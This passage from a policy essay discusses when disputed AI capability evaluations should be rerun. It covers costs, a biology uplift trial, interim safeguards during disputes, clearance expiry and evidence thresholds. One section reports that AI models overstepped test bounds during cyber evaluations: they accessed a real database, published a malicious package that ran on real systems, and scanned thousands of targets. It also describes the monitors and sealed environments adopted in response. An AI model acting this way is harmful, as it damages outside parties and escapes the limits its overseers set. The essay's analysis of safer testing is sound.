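| A false alarm costs 50 | 7% |
| The rerun costs 10 | 14% |
| The rerun catches only 20% of false clearances | 9.5% |

The last row resembles a plain rerun that shares most of the original test's faults. Even the stronger complaint doesn't quite justify such a rerun, so the money would be better spent on a different test.

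The harm from a false clearance is the hardest number to estimate. If it exceeds about 165, even the weaker complaint justifies a rerun. For a biological weapon, someone could defend an estimate so high that almost any doubt would justify one. The number of available testers would then limit how many reruns are possible, so testers should start with the disputes where a week of their work prevents the most expected harm.

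The harm may also fall mostly on people other than the developer. If Norvik would bear only 5 of the 100 units of harm, and the hospital and its patients the rest, then a rerun is worthwhile for Norvik only when the chance of error exceeds 40%, so it could reject both complaints in good faith. This is a strong reason not to let the developer alone decide whether to rerun.

### What repetition costs

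*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face platform, lists the cost of running benchmarks of general capability and AI research. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, testing nine models once on each of nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Doing this eight times would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 for one evaluation and over $75,000 for eight. Some relevant tests are cheap. One pass through METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, costs $140 to $840 in computing.

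Re-scoring can cost more than running the agent did. Grading PaperBench with a small model costs $66 a paper, or $1,320 in all. With OpenAI's larger o1 model as the grader, it costs about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, which is about twice the $8,000 it cost to have an o1 agent attempt the papers.

Testers can save money by using fewer tasks. According to the article, they can shrink question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agentic benchmarks, the factor is at most about 3.5. But a smaller test may not help in a dispute about a threshold, because it may change a model's score even if it preserves the ranking.

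A second attempt can also cost much less than the first. The App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues cost $1,000, but 97.5% of that went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Development used only $25 worth of tokens, so a second team could avoid most of the expense.

These sums are small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model, so cost is a weak reason to let a result stand when the developer pays for the rerun. It is a much stronger reason when a university or nonprofit has to pay. Sharing stored outputs would lower costs, since companies, academics and auditors now often pay separately for nearly identical runs.

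### A biology trial that nobody can quickly repeat

The most realistic evaluations can require far more resources, mainly time and skilled labour. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from three large developers, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI models. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their tasks modelled parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

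Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better on some other measures, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

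The trial didn't show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take some 630 participants, about four times as many as the trial had.

A larger trial couldn't settle a dispute about a release in time, though a critic would have good reason to ask for one. According to METR's post, the first trial cost $1.9 million and a team of four worked on it for over a year. The post describes skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got two new models partway through, one of them only four days before the end, so the original trial didn't test a fixed set of models.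 The same participants couldn't take part again because they were no longer novices.

The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, because adding a model costs little once the participants are there. Developers would keep using quicker benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. In the first trial, the effect was smaller than many experts had expected from the models' strong benchmark scores, which suggests that this check would be useful.

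Hong and colleagues' result should stand as a finding about mid-2025 models used by beginners with four hours of AI training, but it is poor support for clearing a later model. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### When testing does harm

Testing can also harm outsiders, as it did when Claude models broke into three organisations during cyber evaluations. According to Anthropic, one model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. A third scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one.

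Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026. The internal ones resumed after a brief pause, but external tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters. If someone had disputed a cyber result for one of those models in early August, no outside tester could have rerun the evaluation.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that external testing had resumed under new conditions. By default, testers must use a sealed environment without internet access and verify it before every evaluation. Before the real runs, they should check that each task is solvable and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no connection. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

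These are sensible precautions, but they make it impossible to repeat the July tests exactly. The prompts have changed, and the monitor may stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. A new test is therefore a re-evaluation, and testers should report how many runs the monitor stopped, because those stops could make the model look less capable.

The cost rule can include the risk of an accident. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 50 new runs would have a 0.2% chance of causing one. If a break-in also cost 100, this risk would raise the cost of a rerun from 1 to 1.2, and the chance of error needed to justify it from 2.5% to 2.7%. But four of the six runs came from one faulty test, so the average is misleading, and it would be reckless to rerun that test without fixing it.

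### What happens to the model during a dispute

A dispute may last weeks, and someone has to decide what users can do with the model in the meantime. There are three main options.

| Rule during the dispute | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe | Suitable when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The result stands | Attackers can keep using it. | Users lose nothing. | The challenge is vague or weak. |
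| Stricter safeguards apply provisionally | Attackers get less help, if the safeguards work. | Some users lose legitimate help. | The challenge is credible and the developer controls access. |
| The developer suspends access | Attackers lose the model. | All users lose it. | Safeguards have failed, or serious harm is under way. |

Each option has a precedent. Under the EU procedure, a model normally stays available, though the European Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk and an apparent breach of the AI Act. OpenAI chose the second option for Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, and the Fable 5 order led to the third.

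When a credible challenge concerns a model on the developer's servers, provisional safeguards are usually the best choice. Suspending access prevents only the harm that the safeguards would miss, but it takes the model away from everyone. This argument was weaker in the Fable case because the government doubted the safeguards. Even so, the developer could have kept the model available to users whose identity and purpose it had checked, as the government later allowed for Mythos 5.

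The precedent matters too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that the government had set "a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos didn't necessarily need to be restricted yet, but that it might as models become able to do serious harm.

Provisional safeguards should end after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless an independent reviewer finds that the challenge is still credible. Without a deadline, a challenge that met only a low standard of evidence could restrict a model indefinitely. The period should pause while a developer withholds logs or access, since the developer could otherwise wait for the safeguards to lapse.

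None of these options works once the weights are public. If someone credibly challenges a result before then, the developer should postpone releasing the weights until the dispute is over.

### Expiry dates and repeated requests

A clearance with an expiry date would force a review even if nobody had found a fault. That would help outsiders most, because they often lack the access to find faults themselves. Existing requirements come close to an expiry date. The EU's Code of Practice generally requires updated reports on the most capable models every six months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. But the audit covers compliance with SB 315, so a company could pass while relying on an outdated clearance.

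An expiry date works best alongside the triggers for reopening a result, because a better harness may appear a week after a review, or nothing relevant may change for a year. A clearance could lapse after six months unless the developer tests again or explains why new tools, lower prices and recent incidents make no difference. Norvik could renew an unchanged N4 with a short report if its attackers' budget still bought only 50 million tokens. If the clearance expired, the developer could no longer rely on the old result, though this wouldn't mean that the model was dangerous.

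In the EU, a provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. This prevents it from wearing down the Commission with repeated requests, but also delays the correction of obvious mistakes. Limiting requests by their grounds would be better. Norvik could get one retest because of a leftover password and another after retraining N4, but it could not keep asking for retests because it disliked the score. A limit per person would be easy to evade, because the same people could submit the request under another name.

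A time limit on challenges should not apply to faults that the challenger couldn't have known about. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, argues that customers should be able to find out months later whether their tests used a faulty configuration. Irregular, the firm behind the environment in the Claude incidents, traced its customers' public disclosures to one problem in a single scenario. OpenAI was another affected customer. A customer that learned of the problem only months later should still be able to challenge its result.

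### A lower bar for evidence of danger

Some developers already require less evidence to begin a closer examination than to end one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework under which in-depth testing begins if preliminary tests "cannot rule out" proficiency in hazardous capabilities, so the company doesn't first have to show that the model has them.

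The cost rule supports this asymmetry. Suppose the first test raised an alarm and Norvik wants a rerun to replace it. The rerun is the same as before, so it clears 90% of safe models, saving 10 each time, but it also clears 20% of dangerous ones, at a cost of 100 each. If x is the chance that the alarm is false, the rerun pays when

$$9x>1+20(1-x),\qquad\text{that is, when } x>\frac{21}{29}\approx 72\%$$

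The same test is worth rerunning on a disputed clearance if the chance of error is above 2.5%, but on a disputed alarm only if it is above 72%. The thresholds differ because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm and because the rerun misses one dangerous model in five. If Norvik proposed a better test that missed only one in a hundred, the threshold for a disputed alarm would fall to 20%. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards should therefore look for a more sensitive test before asking to rerun the old one.

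The two sides also need different numbers of runs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that measuring average performance requires large samples, but finding out what an agent can do under favourable conditions does not. A critic may therefore need only one fair takeover, while Norvik needs many failures.

The main objection is that safeguards would become easy to add and almost impossible to remove. If five critics each ran a test and any one alarm could keep N4 restricted, every safe model would have a 23% chance of a false alarm. Security staff at hospitals would lose useful help, and developers might stop cooperating with testers who can only make things worse for them.

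This is a good reason to limit what a low standard of evidence can justify. Credible evidence of danger should be enough for a test and temporary safeguards. Lasting restrictions should depend on all the results, including those that showed no sign of danger. If N4 then passes a more sensitive test, Norvik should be able to remove the extra filter without proving that no attacker could ever succeed.
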